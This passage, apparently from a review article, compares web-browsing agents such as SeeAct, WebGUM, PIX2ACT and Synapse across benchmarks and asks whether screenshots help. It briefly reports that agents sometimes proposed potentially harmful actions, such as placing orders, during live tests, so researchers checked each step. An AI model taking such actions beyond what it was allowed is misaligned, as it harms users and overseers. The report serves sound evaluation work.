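Zheng and colleagues then ran the same 90 tasks, 30 from each test set, on live websites. They built a tool that passes screenshots and page elements to the agent and turns its answers into browser actions. They updated expired dates, such as those in flight searches, and replaced tasks that were no longer possible because a website had changed. A person watched every step and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

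The table compares whole-task success on live sites with two scores for the recorded pages. The first score requires every step to match the recording, and the second allows one wrong step.

| Agent | Recorded, no errors | Recorded, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
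| SeeAct, oracle | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Of 90 tasks on live sites, SeeAct with textual choices completed 34 (37.8%), GPT-4 completed 12 and Flan-T5 completed 8. The 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 48% for SeeAct and 8% to 22% for GPT-4, so SeeAct is clearly the better agent here. However, SeeAct's model, GPT-4V, differs from GPT-4 in more than the ability to see, so the screenshot may not explain the whole gap. The four-task difference between GPT-4 and Flan-T5 is too small to show which is better.

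The comparison wasn't perfectly even. SeeAct could also press Enter and end the task when it judged the task finished, while GPT-4 and Flan-T5 had only the original actions of clicking, typing and selecting. An agent that can't press Enter may get stuck after typing a query into a box that has no search button.

All four agents did worse on longer tasks, and the oracle version's lead over textual choices grew with task length. This is probably because an early wrong click can spoil every later step, and longer tasks leave more chances for one.

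### One recorded route among several

SeeAct with textual choices completed 3 of the 90 tasks on recorded pages and 34 on live ones, so the two tests must measure rather different things.

On recorded pages, unlike on the live site, an agent gets no credit for a valid route that differs from the recorded user's. In one task, the user opened a "More" page and then clicked "Natural products database". GPT-4V reached the same place in one click, through a "Natural products information" link on the first page. This succeeds on the live site, and is arguably better than the recorded route, but it fails the whole task on the recording. Filling in a form's fields in a different order also fails on the recording.

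Live sites also allow an agent to recover from its mistakes. In another example, the agent entered an invalid phone number while signing up for a medical appointment. GPT-4V saw the error message on the page and decided to correct the number before continuing. A recording of a person who typed the number correctly doesn't include the error message, so the offline test can't measure this skill.

But recorded pages are easier in one respect, because the test supplies the correct page and history at every step. An agent can make a serious mistake at step two and still start step three in the right place. On a live site, it has to continue from whatever state the mistake left the site in.

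This probably explains the odd results for Flan-T5. It completed 24.4% of the recorded tasks with at most one error, twice as many as SeeAct with textual choices, but only 8.9% on live sites. It had been trained to reproduce recorded sequences of actions, so it often stayed close to them when the test returned it to the recorded sequence after each error. It seems to have been much less able to work out what to do when nothing corrected it. SeeAct did worse on the recorded tasks but better on live sites. Anyone choosing between the two by step success rate would have picked Flan-T5 for familiar websites, even though SeeAct was the better choice on the live web.

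Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference route. An agent that learned how those sites work today could lose points for using that knowledge.

Live tests need a person or a reliable automatic judge to assess each task, and nobody can repeat a test exactly because the websites will have changed.

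### What people did in the 51.1%

The paper's abstract gives the 51.1% figure with the condition that people manually turned the agent's plans into actions. GPT-4V wrote descriptions such as "click the 'Find Your Truck' button", and a person found the button and clicked it. The figure measures the quality of the plans, but the agent could not have been deployed without a person to carry them out.

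The 37.8% result for textual choices is the one to use for SeeAct as a working system. Even this version had help from the researchers, who closed pop-up advertisements by hand during the tests, although they say that SeeAct could suggest closing them itself. They also prohibited logging in, submitting final forms and other potentially harmful actions, such as placing an order. Success therefore meant getting a task to the point where a real user would confirm it. Zheng and colleagues report that the agents sometimes proposed potentially harmful actions, so a person checked each action before it ran.

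The 13-point difference between the two live results also reflects more than grounding. In the oracle condition, GPT-4V saw the part of the page in view and could ask to scroll, and the person doing the clicking wasn't limited to the ranker's 50 candidates. The offline comparison, where the gap was 20 to 32 points per step, is better controlled. Both comparisons indicate that grounding was a serious problem. But the oracle agent still failed 44 of the 90 tasks, so perfect grounding would have fixed less than half of the failures on live sites.

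### Newer agents that did no better

More than a year later, Xue and colleagues retested SeeAct alongside five newer agents. They were suspicious of the success rates, some close to 90%, that companies and developers were reporting on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. They wrote a trivial agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks.

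Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. About two thirds of the tasks come from Mind2Web, some of them rewritten, and the researchers wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They left out ambiguous tasks and websites with strong bot protection. Every agent starts on the task's website and is told not to use Google. The trivial search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks. At least two people judged each attempt by the other agents, and a third settled disagreements.

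| Agent | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's own | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0% |

When Xue and colleagues first announced the results in April 2025, only Operator outperformed SeeAct. They added Claude 3.7 in a later version. They call it surprising that SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, matched most of its successors.

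This is less surprising given the second column. SeeAct ran here on GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4V of the original paper. The open-source agents Browser Use and Agent-E ran on the same model with the same 25-step limit. The test therefore compared three agent designs on one model, and their results were within 8 tasks of each other out of 300, a difference well within chance. This is good evidence that a year of work on agent design had added little for this model, but it doesn't show that the 2024 version of SeeAct was as good as the agents of 2025.

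The comparison with the two leaders, Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, is much less controlled because they had different models, different tools and more time. Claude could take up to 50 steps, and Operator's attempts often exceeded 100 screenshots. On tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while most other agents took about as many as a person. Xue and colleagues credit Operator's success partly to this extra exploration, and to checking its work and using a site's filters. The weaker agents often relied on a single search query. When the task was to find the cheapest Samsung or LG monitor with a certain size, resolution and panel type, three of them only typed the requirements into the search box.

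The two Claude agents are more useful to compare because they used the same software to control the browser. Success rose from 29.0% with Claude 3.5 to 56.3% with Claude 3.7. This suggests that a better model can make far more difference than the three open-source designs did, though other things may also have changed between those runs.

SeeAct scored much lower on longer tasks. *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published scores run by the company Steel, lists it at 60.2% on easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps, 25.2% on medium tasks, and 8.1% on tasks of eleven steps or more. By June 2026, the tracker ranked SeeAct with GPT-4o eighteenth.

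Three of SeeAct's five authors also worked on *An Illusion of Progress?*, which is a reason to treat the favourable headline result with some care. However, people labelled every attempt, and the team released the labels for others to check.

### The same scaffold with ten model settings

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, provide a broader test of how much SeeAct's design contributes. They separate an agent into its model and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. On Online-Mind2Web, they ran SeeAct's scaffold with ten models or model settings and Browser Use's with the same ten. ("High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.)

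| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use | SeeAct's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7% | 18.3% | +13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7% | 39.3% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3% | 39.3% | −9.0 |
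| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 |

SeeAct with GPT-5 had the highest score, even though the scaffold is a year and a half older than the model. Part of that result is due to the model, since the same scaffold scored 26.7% with the weakest model.

Averaged over the ten rows, SeeAct scores 33.4% and Browser Use 32.2%, so neither scaffold is better in general. This agrees with the near-tie that Xue and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But when Browser Use replaced SeeAct, o4-mini scored 12 or 13 points lower and Claude 3.7 scored up to about 10 points higher. These differences are nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the SeeAct column, so the tie with GPT-4o may reflect that model more than the two designs.

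Kapoor and colleagues say that OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser Use. GPT-4.1 is an exception. The four rows where SeeAct leads all involve OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Perhaps these models benefit more from SeeAct's open-ended request to plan in words, but this is a guess, since extra reasoning had no such effect on the Claude models.

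Each figure comes from a single run, because repeating the evaluations would have been too expensive. With 300 tasks, a gap of 10 points is probably real, but a gap of 2 or 3 could easily be luck. The SeeAct scaffold in these tests may also differ from the one in the original January 2024 paper. GitHub's *SeeAct*, the project's code page, lists a new software package in April 2024, support for other models in May and a set-of-mark option in July.

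A model's score can depend heavily on the agent software used with it. Claude 3.7 scored 28.3% with SeeAct and 38.3% with Browser Use in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, and 56.3% with Anthropic's computer-use tools in a human-judged test by Xue and colleagues. The two studies were run at different times and may have judged success differently, so the full 28-point difference isn't reliable. Even so, a team that tried Claude 3.7 only with SeeAct would probably have badly underestimated it.

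SeeAct looks better still on price. With Claude Sonnet 4, SeeAct scored 36.7% and cost 246 dollars for the full set of tasks, while Browser Use scored 40.0% and cost 1,577 dollars. However, *Online Mind2Web*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, reports that a fault discovered in October 2026 had counted some of the costs twice, and that the maintainers had not yet worked out new figures. Even if the fault affected only the Browser Use run, that run would still have cost about three times as much as SeeAct's.

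That page still ranked SeeAct with GPT-5 first in late October 2026. However, the maintainers have stopped adding new models, and the newest one listed dates from August 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how SeeAct's scaffold would perform with the models of late 2026.

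## Why the five systems' scores cannot be ranked

The five systems' headline scores look like entries in a league table, but each comes from a different test.

| | WebGPT | WebGUM | PIX2ACT | WebAgent | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2021 | May 2023 | Mid-2023 | July 2023 | January 2024 |
| Observation | Page as plain text | HTML and two screenshots | One screenshot | HTML | Screenshot, then a list of HTML elements |
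| Action format | Ten text commands | Click or type, by element | Mouse and keyboard, by coordinates | Python programs that act on elements | Click, type or select, by element |
| Model and size | GPT-3, 175 billion | Flan-T5, 3 billion, with a small image encoder | Pix2Struct, 282 million | HTML-T5, up to 3 billion, and Flan-U-PaLM, 540 billion | GPT-4V, size undisclosed |
| Training data | 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons | 401,000 demonstrations, mostly by other agents | About 890,000 human demonstrations and 826,000 search episodes | 900 scripted episodes | None for GPT-4V |
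| Benchmark and metric | ELI5 questions, preference over human answers | MiniWoB++, success rate on 56 tasks | MiniWoB++, mean score on 59 tasks | Three live sites, success rate on 20 tasks each | Live sites, success rate on 90 tasks |
| Headline score | 56% | 94.2% | 96.2 | 65%, 70% and 80% | 37.8% (51.1% with a person clicking) |

WebGUM and PIX2ACT were both tested on MiniWoB++ and WebShop, and WebGUM, SeeAct and WebAgent's HTML-T5 were all tested on Mind2Web. Even on the same benchmark, the tasks, the metric or the training usually differ.

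### MiniWoB++: 31 tasks in common

The scores of PIX2ACT and WebGUM are not directly comparable, mainly because they come from different sets of tasks, with only 31 tasks in common. PIX2ACT, which uses no HTML, scored 96.2, two points higher than WebGUM, but its figure is a mean score that can include partial credit, while WebGUM's is a success rate.

Shaw and colleagues left out tasks with scrolling because they couldn't easily convert the recorded scrolls into PIX2ACT's actions. They also left out most tasks that involve copying text, and a task with a drop-down list that their browser software didn't support properly. These exclusions removed booking a flight and choosing from a list, two of the three tasks where screenshots raised WebGUM's success rate the most. WebGUM's task set, in turn, has no dragging, sliders or colour wheels.

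Shaw and colleagues say they selected tasks by what they could convert, without regard to performance, but the selection still affected the averages. PIX2ACT averages 97.2 on the 28 tasks that only it attempted. WebGUM averages 90.8% on the 25 that only it attempted, because these include guessing a number (43%), setting a number with small up and down buttons (11%) and acting on all matching social media posts (52%).

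Averaging the published per-task results over the 31 shared tasks reverses the order:

| Agent | Observation | Average on the 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | HTML | 98.5 |
| CC-Net | DOM and screenshot | 97.0 |
| WebGUM | HTML and screenshots | 96.9 |
| PIX2ACT | Screenshot | 95.3 |
| People | Screen | 94.0 |

WebGUM's lead over PIX2ACT here is also weak evidence that HTML helps. Nearly all of it comes from one task, ticking checkboxes whose labels only resemble the words in the instruction, on which WebGUM scored 100 and PIX2ACT 61. Without that task, WebGUM averages 96.8 and PIX2ACT 96.5. PIX2ACT had scored 91 on the task before its second stage of training, so the low score seems to be a side effect of that training rather than a limit of what the agent could see. PIX2ACT also did five of the 31 tasks in versions without animation.

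Comparisons within the papers can also mix different sets of tasks. Furuta and colleagues report that WebGUM, tested on 56 tasks, beat both CC-Net and people, but the 93.5% average they give for each covers all 104 tasks. On the same 56 tasks, CC-Net averages about 96% and people about 94%, so WebGUM no longer leads CC-Net and is roughly level with people.

Scores published under the same system name can also come from different versions. The WebGUM column in the PIX2ACT paper comes from an earlier model, which scored 0 on entering a time and on selecting shades of a colour, whereas the later WebGUM scored 100% on both.

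### Text agents had almost solved these tasks

The agent in the top row of that table, *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reads the page's HTML rather than a screenshot. It prompts GPT-3.5 without training the model. (This is a different Zheng from the one behind SeeAct.) Given a new task, Synapse searches a memory of solved tasks for the most similar ones. It then shortens the page's HTML to the relevant parts, and for very long pages the model writes a small program to do this. Finally, it prompts the model with complete solved episodes, in which pages and actions alternate.

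Showing the model whole episodes lets it issue several actions before it looks at the page again. For example, to delete a file ending in ".gif" from a simulated terminal, the model types the command that lists the files and presses Enter without checking the page in between. It then reads the list and deletes the right file.

Synapse succeeded 99.2% of the time on 64 tasks, using examples from 48 of them. Furuta and colleagues list an earlier version, the one in the table above, at 98.5% on 63 tasks. They also list two other prompted agents that read only HTML. RCI, which has the model criticise and correct its own output, reached 90.6% with GPT-3.5 and 94.0% with GPT-4 on 54 tasks. AdaPlanner, which revises its plan when something goes wrong, reached 92.9% on 53 tasks. Each of these agents used roughly a hundred demonstrations, while WebGUM used 401,000.

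On the 54 tasks that WebGUM and the earlier Synapse have in common, Synapse averages 98.6% and WebGUM 93.9%, but WebGUM did much better at booking a flight, scoring 98% to Synapse's 76%. According to Zheng, Wang and colleagues, most of Synapse's failures came from faulty reasoning, such as miscounting shapes that the HTML described.

Synapse, a text agent, scores 99% on the 64 tasks it attempted, so those tasks can tell us little about how much seeing the page helps. The benchmark's other 40 tasks include most of the dragging, drawing and slider tasks, and no prompted text agent in these papers has a score on them. PIX2ACT does well on many of these, but they require mouse movements that the text agents lacked, so its success isn't clearly due to seeing the page.

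A near-perfect score on MiniWoB++ also does not imply a generally capable agent. On the six new tasks that Furuta and colleagues made by combining old ones, Synapse averaged 73.8%, about the same as WebGUM without screenshots. Synapse never succeeded at clicking a link and then closing a dialog.

### WebShop: score against score

On WebShop, the simulated shop, WebGUM's success rate of 45.0% can't be compared with PIX2ACT's task score of 46.7, because the task score gives credit for a partly suitable purchase and the success rate doesn't. WebGUM's task score is 67.5, about 21 points higher than PIX2ACT's.

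Shaw and colleagues don't report a success rate for PIX2ACT. That rate could be far below its score, as it is for the fixed rule that buys the first search result.

This is the best-matched test that WebGUM and PIX2ACT share. Each was tested on 500 instructions and trained on human demonstrations from the same collection, 840 for WebGUM and 1,012 for PIX2ACT. The obvious remaining difference is that WebGUM has more than ten times as many parameters.

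Model size probably isn't the main reason for the gap. WebShop's original imitation agent combined two language models much smaller than WebGUM's, yet it scored 59.9, 13 points above PIX2ACT. Unlike PIX2ACT, both that agent and WebGUM could read the page's text directly and choose from commands designed for the shop.

The commands could affect the scores a good deal, because PIX2ACT needs more actions to do the same thing. Suppose a purchase takes one agent five actions and another ten, and each action succeeds 95% of the time. The first agent would complete 77% of its purchases and the second 60%, even if they understood the page equally well.

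WebN-T5, which lacks Flan-T5's training on instructions, scored 61.0, so that training may account for around 6 of the 21 points. The rest could come from reading the text directly, from the simpler commands or from both. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test a screenshot-only agent with the shop's own commands.

### Mind2Web: fine-tuned text against prompted vision

Mind2Web has results for all three approaches to real websites. The table gives the step success rates, with Synapse added for comparison.

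| Agent | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-T5 | Yes | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| WebGUM | Yes | 53.7% | 41.6% | 41.4% |
| SeeAct, textual choices | No | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Synapse with GPT-3.5 | No | 30.6% | 24.2% | 26.4% |

HTML-T5, which does not use images, beats SeeAct by 10 to 18 points. But Gur and colleagues fine-tuned HTML-T5 on about a thousand recorded tasks from this dataset, while SeeAct's model, GPT-4V, had no such training. HTML-T5's lead is largest on new tasks from familiar websites, where fine-tuning should help the most.

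WebGUM apparently received no screenshots in this test, so the table has no agent that was both fine-tuned on Mind2Web and given screenshots. Among the prompted agents, SeeAct scores 8 to 10 points higher than Synapse, but it also uses a stronger model, GPT-4V rather than GPT-3.5.

Zheng and colleagues, who built SeeAct, provide a more closely matched comparison with text-only GPT-4. On the same 90 tasks, SeeAct scored about 6 to 12 points higher. The prompts still differed, since GPT-4 was given three worked examples and chose among five elements at a time, while SeeAct's GPT-4V was given no examples, planned first and chose among 17.

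SeeAct's scores also come from the cleaned version of the dataset. The cleaning seems to have little effect on scores, since a Flan-T5 fine-tuned on Mind2Web scored 52.0%, 38.9% and 39.6% on the original version and 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9% on the cleaned one. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little here, but the cleaning can't explain HTML-T5's lead over SeeAct.

### A small text model decides what the agents can choose

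HTML-T5, WebGUM and SeeAct with textual choices all depend on a small ranking model, with 86 million parameters, trained by Deng and colleagues. If the right element isn't among the ranking model's top 50, the agent fails the step however well it understands the page.

The top 50 elements included the right one 88.9% of the time for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% on new websites and 85.7% in new subject areas. These figures are the ceiling on the step success rate, and the ceiling for whole tasks is much lower. If omissions were independent from step to step, an agent that always chose correctly from the list would complete only about 44% of seven-step tasks on familiar websites and 33% on new ones. Omissions probably cluster on difficult pages, which would make the true ceilings somewhat higher.

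This ranker reads only text, which makes it an awkward basis for comparing text with vision. It is presumably most likely to miss an icon or a button with an uninformative label, which are the elements a screenshot should help with. The ranker was also trained on Mind2Web's training set, so part of SeeAct was trained on this dataset.

Yet the ranker can also help an agent by removing distractions. For Synapse, Zheng, Wang and colleagues shortened the list from 50 elements to 5, which reduced how often it contained the right element from 86% to 53%. GPT-3.5's step success on new tasks nevertheless rose from 17.4% to 25.2%. They had also replaced the multiple-choice questions with a request to write the action directly, so the shorter list may not explain the whole gain. Still, the model has little to search through in a list of five, and the final score depends on the ranker as well as the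 model.

Other researchers got better results without the trained ranker. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) introduced an agent that condenses a long page into short summaries and looks up the parts it needs. Using Google's PaLM 2-L, this agent's step success was roughly 5 to 10 points higher than that of the same model with the trained ranker. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that the ranker significantly lowered performance, and gives results both with and without it. Whether the ranker's shortlist helps probably depends on how well the model handles a long page.

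*ScribeAgent* (2024) also describes how Mind2Web can mark a working click wrong when an agent picks its target from the full page. For example, a "Search" button often contains a smaller element that holds the word itself. Clicking either one starts the search, but Mind2Web can count the inner one as an error. Scores from the full page and scores from a shortlist are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

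### WebGPT and WebAgent stand apart

WebGPT's 56% is how often people preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators, so 50% would mean the two were equally good. On the other tests, a system scoring 50% would have failed half the tasks, and WebGPT couldn't attempt most of those tasks.

WebAgent's and SeeAct's success rates on live websites cannot be compared directly, because the two systems had different preparation. Gur and colleagues trained WebAgent on hundreds of episodes from three sites, then tested it on those same sites with similar instructions, where its success rates were 65% to 80%. SeeAct had a success rate of 37.8% across many sites, without any such preparation.

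HTML-T5's results give some idea of how much scores depend on the test. As WebAgent's planner, it helped complete most of the tasks on live websites. On Mind2Web, where it worked without WebAgent's code-writing model and had to match every recorded step, it completed at most about a tenth of the tasks.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To measure what a screenshot adds, researchers should run one model on one set of tasks with one metric and change only the observation. If they fine-tune the model, they should train each version on the same demonstrations and more than once. Adding 54,000 demonstrations raised WebGUM's HTML-only score by 13 points, more than most gaps between the systems discussed here.

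The action format is harder to keep constant, because an agent with only a screenshot can't name an element by its number in the HTML. The text and screenshot versions could both click on coordinates, with the positions of the elements written into the HTML. Or both could describe their actions in words and use the same separate method to find the target.

Scoring each stage separately would help too. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) does this for SeeAct, dividing each step into predicting the action, finding the element and choosing among the answers from different groups of candidates. It also adds alternative valid actions to Mind2Web, so an agent doesn't lose points just for doing the task differently.

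Any shortlist of elements should be the same for every version, and it shouldn't come from a ranker that reads only text. The tasks should include some that depend on appearance and some that don't. Results for the two kinds should be reported separately, because a combined average would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind were included.

The test also has to be large. With 300 tasks and success rates near 50%, two agents need to differ by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task usually reduces that margin.

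## Does a screenshot help an agent that already has the HTML?

On small practice pages, a screenshot seems to help an agent that already has the HTML. WebGUM succeeded 5.5 percentage points more often with screenshots than without, and Furuta and colleagues found a gain of about that size or larger in every pair of models they trained. But two fifths of the 5.5 points remained when they replaced the screenshots with blank images, so not all of the gain came from seeing the page. On real websites, researchers have rarely changed only the input. The results of the closest attempts range from a loss of several points to a gain of two.

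### WebGUM with the wrong pictures

Furuta and colleagues tested whether the trained WebGUM model used its screenshots by replacing them with incorrect images. In one test, every image was plain white. In another, the images showed the starting state of randomly chosen MiniWoB++ tasks, so the model might receive the HTML of an email inbox with a screenshot of a page of checkboxes. The HTML was always correct.

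| Model and images at test time | Success rate | Lead over the HTML-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on HTML only, no images | 88.7% | – |
| Trained with screenshots, white images | 90.9% | 2.2 |
| Trained with screenshots, random screenshots | 92.2% | 3.5 |
| Trained with screenshots, correct screenshots | 94.2% | 5.5 |

Given a white image, which contains no information about the page, the model still beat the HTML-only version by 2.2 points. The other 3.3 points of the gain depended on the correct screenshot.

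Furuta and colleagues call the white-image result comparable to the HTML-only one and conclude that WebGUM successfully combines vision with HTML. The 3.3-point difference between the scores with correct and white images supports that conclusion. Both scores come from the same trained model on the same 56 tasks, so chance variation between training runs can't explain the difference. Each score is based on 5,600 attempts, so the sampling error is only about 0.3 or 0.4 points.

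The 2.2-point gap is harder to interpret because it is between two models that were trained separately. The model with screenshots may have had a luckier training run. Training with screenshots may also have made it better at reading HTML, perhaps because the extra input made the demonstrations harder to memorise. A useful control would be a model trained on white images from the start. If it also scored about 91%, the gap would have nothing to do with what the screenshots show.

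Even the 3.3 points may overstate how much the screenshots contribute. WebGUM had presumably never seen a blank page in training, so part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar input disrupting the network rather than from the missing information.

The random screenshots fit this suspicion, since the model did better with them than with white images. Furuta and colleagues suggest that some of the random images happened to come from the right task, but this can explain little of the 1.3-point difference. If all 56 tasks were equally likely, one image in 56 would come from the right task. Even if those images were as useful as the correct ones, they would add only 3.3 ÷ 56, or about 0.06 points. It seems more likely that an ordinary-looking page disrupts the model less than a white one does. In that case, the correct screenshot may add closer to 2.0 points, the difference between the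 last two rows of the table.

WebGUM still succeeded 92.2% of the time when given a screenshot of the wrong page, so it evidently makes most of its decisions on these pages from the HTML.

### The gain appears in all six pairs of models

Furuta and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. But they repeated the comparison with language models of three sizes and different amounts of training data, which gives six pairs of models.

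| Language model | Demonstrations | HTML only | With screenshots | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 2,800 | 55.7% | 61.1% | 5.4 | 12% |
| 220 million | 68,000 | 56.3% | 62.3% | 6.0 | 14% |
| 220 million | 347,000 | 57.2% | 66.1% | 8.9 | 21% |
| 770 million | 347,000 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 5.0 | 18% |
| 3 billion | 347,000 | 75.5% | 80.3% | 4.8 | 20% |
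| 3 billion | 401,000 | 88.7% | 94.2% | 5.5 | 49% |

If screenshots made no difference, all six pairs would favour them by chance about once in 64 times, and gains this large in every pair would be rarer still. So training with screenshots probably helps on this benchmark. How much of the gain comes from the content of the images is unclear, because Furuta and colleagues report the white-image test for only one model.

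With 347,000 demonstrations, the gain from screenshots fell from 8.9 points in the smallest model to 4.8 in the largest. Screenshots removed about a fifth of the failures at all three sizes, but the better models had fewer failures to begin with. The smaller gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a better language model needs pictures less.

More data made screenshots more useful to the smallest model. Going from 2,800 demonstrations to 347,000 raised its success rate by 5.0 points with screenshots and by 1.5 without them. This may be because its image encoder had learned from photographs of objects and had to learn what web pages look like from the demonstrations.

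The 49% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because two tasks, selecting shades of a colour and choosing from a drop-down list, account for about 3.1 of the 5.5 points. Synapse, the prompted agent that reads only HTML, solved both every time. If the HTML-only WebGUM had also learned those two tasks, screenshots would have added about 2.4 points.

Still, screenshots improved the model with an image encoder of only 86 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version with screenshots scored 80.3%, slightly more than the 79.0% of a text-only version with 11 billion parameters.

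### Training on HTML gained more than adding screenshots

HTML-T5, the text-only model from WebAgent, provides another comparison because Gur and colleagues trained it on the same 347,000 demonstrations and tested it on the same 56 tasks. All three models below have about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | HTML | 75.5% |
| Flan-T5 with an image encoder (WebGUM) | HTML and screenshots | 80.3% |
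| HTML-T5 | HTML | 85.6% |

Adding screenshots to Flan-T5 gained 4.8 points, while replacing Flan-T5 with a model built for HTML gained 10.1. So at least some of WebGUM's gain from screenshots could probably have come from using a model that reads HTML better.

HTML-T5 differs from Flan-T5 in several ways, including its pre-training on HTML and its attention pattern. It also accepts 16,000 tokens of input, four times as many as WebGUM. The longer input is probably not the main reason for its lead, because pages in this benchmark average only about 500 tokens. When Gur and colleagues doubled the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens in smaller models, success rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. They didn't separately test the increase from 4,096 to 16,000, though, and a few tasks, such as booking a flight, do have long pages.

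HTML-T5 still failed 14.4% of the time, and neither paper tests it with screenshots. Screenshots might have fixed some of those failures, or they might have helped only with what it had already learned from the HTML. Its successor, HTML-T5++, reached a 95.2% success rate by adding training data, still without screenshots, so the benchmark leaves little room for them to help a strong text model.

### SeeAct changed the prompt as well as the input

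On recorded pages from real websites, SeeAct's step success rate was higher than text-only GPT-4's by 6.8 points on new tasks, 5.7 on new websites and 12.3 in new subject areas. The comparison used 30 tasks from each test set, or about 200 steps per set. Either of the two smaller leads could be chance, but the average lead of 8.3 points over roughly 600 steps probably isn't.

Zheng and colleagues compare SeeAct, which uses GPT-4V, with a text agent that uses GPT-4 Turbo. They present this as a comparison between models with and without vision, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

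The prompts differ too, since only SeeAct's includes an instruction to plan in words before choosing an element. Writing out a plan often helps a language model with or without a picture, so some of SeeAct's lead may come from the planning.

The format of the multiple-choice questions could also matter. SeeAct divides the 50 candidate elements into three groups, while the text agent divides them into ten groups of five and then compares the winners. Suppose a model correctly answers "none of these" 90% of the time when a group doesn't contain the right element. It would reject both wrong groups 81% of the time with three groups, but all nine wrong groups only 39% of the time with ten. The real disadvantage is smaller than these made-up figures suggest because GPT-4 can discard a bad choice in later rounds, but the text agent still has more wrong choices to eliminate.

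The obvious control is to run GPT-4V with SeeAct's prompt and the HTML but no screenshot. Zheng and colleagues don't report this, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lead comes from the screenshot. Their oracle test doesn't isolate the screenshot's effect either, because GPT-4V has the screenshot there too.

### BLIP-2 did no better than the text model it started from

The same paper contains a closer comparison, which came out differently. Zheng and colleagues took a Flan-T5 they had already fine-tuned on Mind2Web, the dataset of recorded tasks, and used it as the language model in BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a small bridging network. They then trained the language model and the bridge on the same tasks with screenshots, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

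| | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success, Flan-T5 (text) | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Step success, BLIP-2 (text and screenshot) | 47.0% | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| Element accuracy, Flan-T5 | 57.1% | 43.8% | 41.4% |
| Element accuracy, BLIP-2 | 50.1% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| Operation F1, Flan-T5 | 75.7 | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| Operation F1, BLIP-2 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

BLIP-2 was slightly better at choosing an action, such as clicking or typing a certain word, but on two of the three test sets it was worse at choosing which element to act on. Its step success fell by 6.5 points on new tasks, too large a drop to attribute to chance in a test of 1,339 steps.

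Zheng and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and may miss small details. They also used the encoder as is, and it may not suit screenshots of web pages. Finally, people had checked the screenshots in the test sets but not those in the training set, so some training pages may not have rendered properly.

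All three explanations concern how well the model could use the picture, which seems right. BLIP-2 began with a working text model and received the same text, so it could have kept Flan-T5's score by learning to ignore the screenshots. The loss must therefore come from the extra training or from distracting visual input, and it doesn't show that the screenshots lacked useful information.

WebGUM avoided some of these problems by training the image encoder along with the language model and using tiny pages with few small details to miss. The PIX2ACT experiments also suggest that earlier practice at reading web pages makes a large difference to how much a model gets out of a screenshot. BLIP-2's encoder had no such practice before this test and couldn't gain any during it.

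Both models also depended on the text-only ranker's shortlist, which may have left out some of the icons that a screenshot would help with most.

### GPT-4o on 52 recorded pages

Schiepanski and Piël gave GPT-4o the same text with and without the screenshot, a test that is missing for GPT-4V. They took 18 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, six at each of three difficulty levels, and recorded the 52 noticeably different pages that a person visited while completing them. For each page, the model had to name the elements it would use to make progress on the task.

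The full input was a screenshot with numbered boxes around the interactive elements, plus a text list giving each numbered element's type and the text inside it. The second version had only the list.

| Input | Success rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, and list | 65% | 3,754 |
| List alone | 63% | 1,461 |
| Raw HTML, cut off at 8,192 tokens | 38% | 8,121 |
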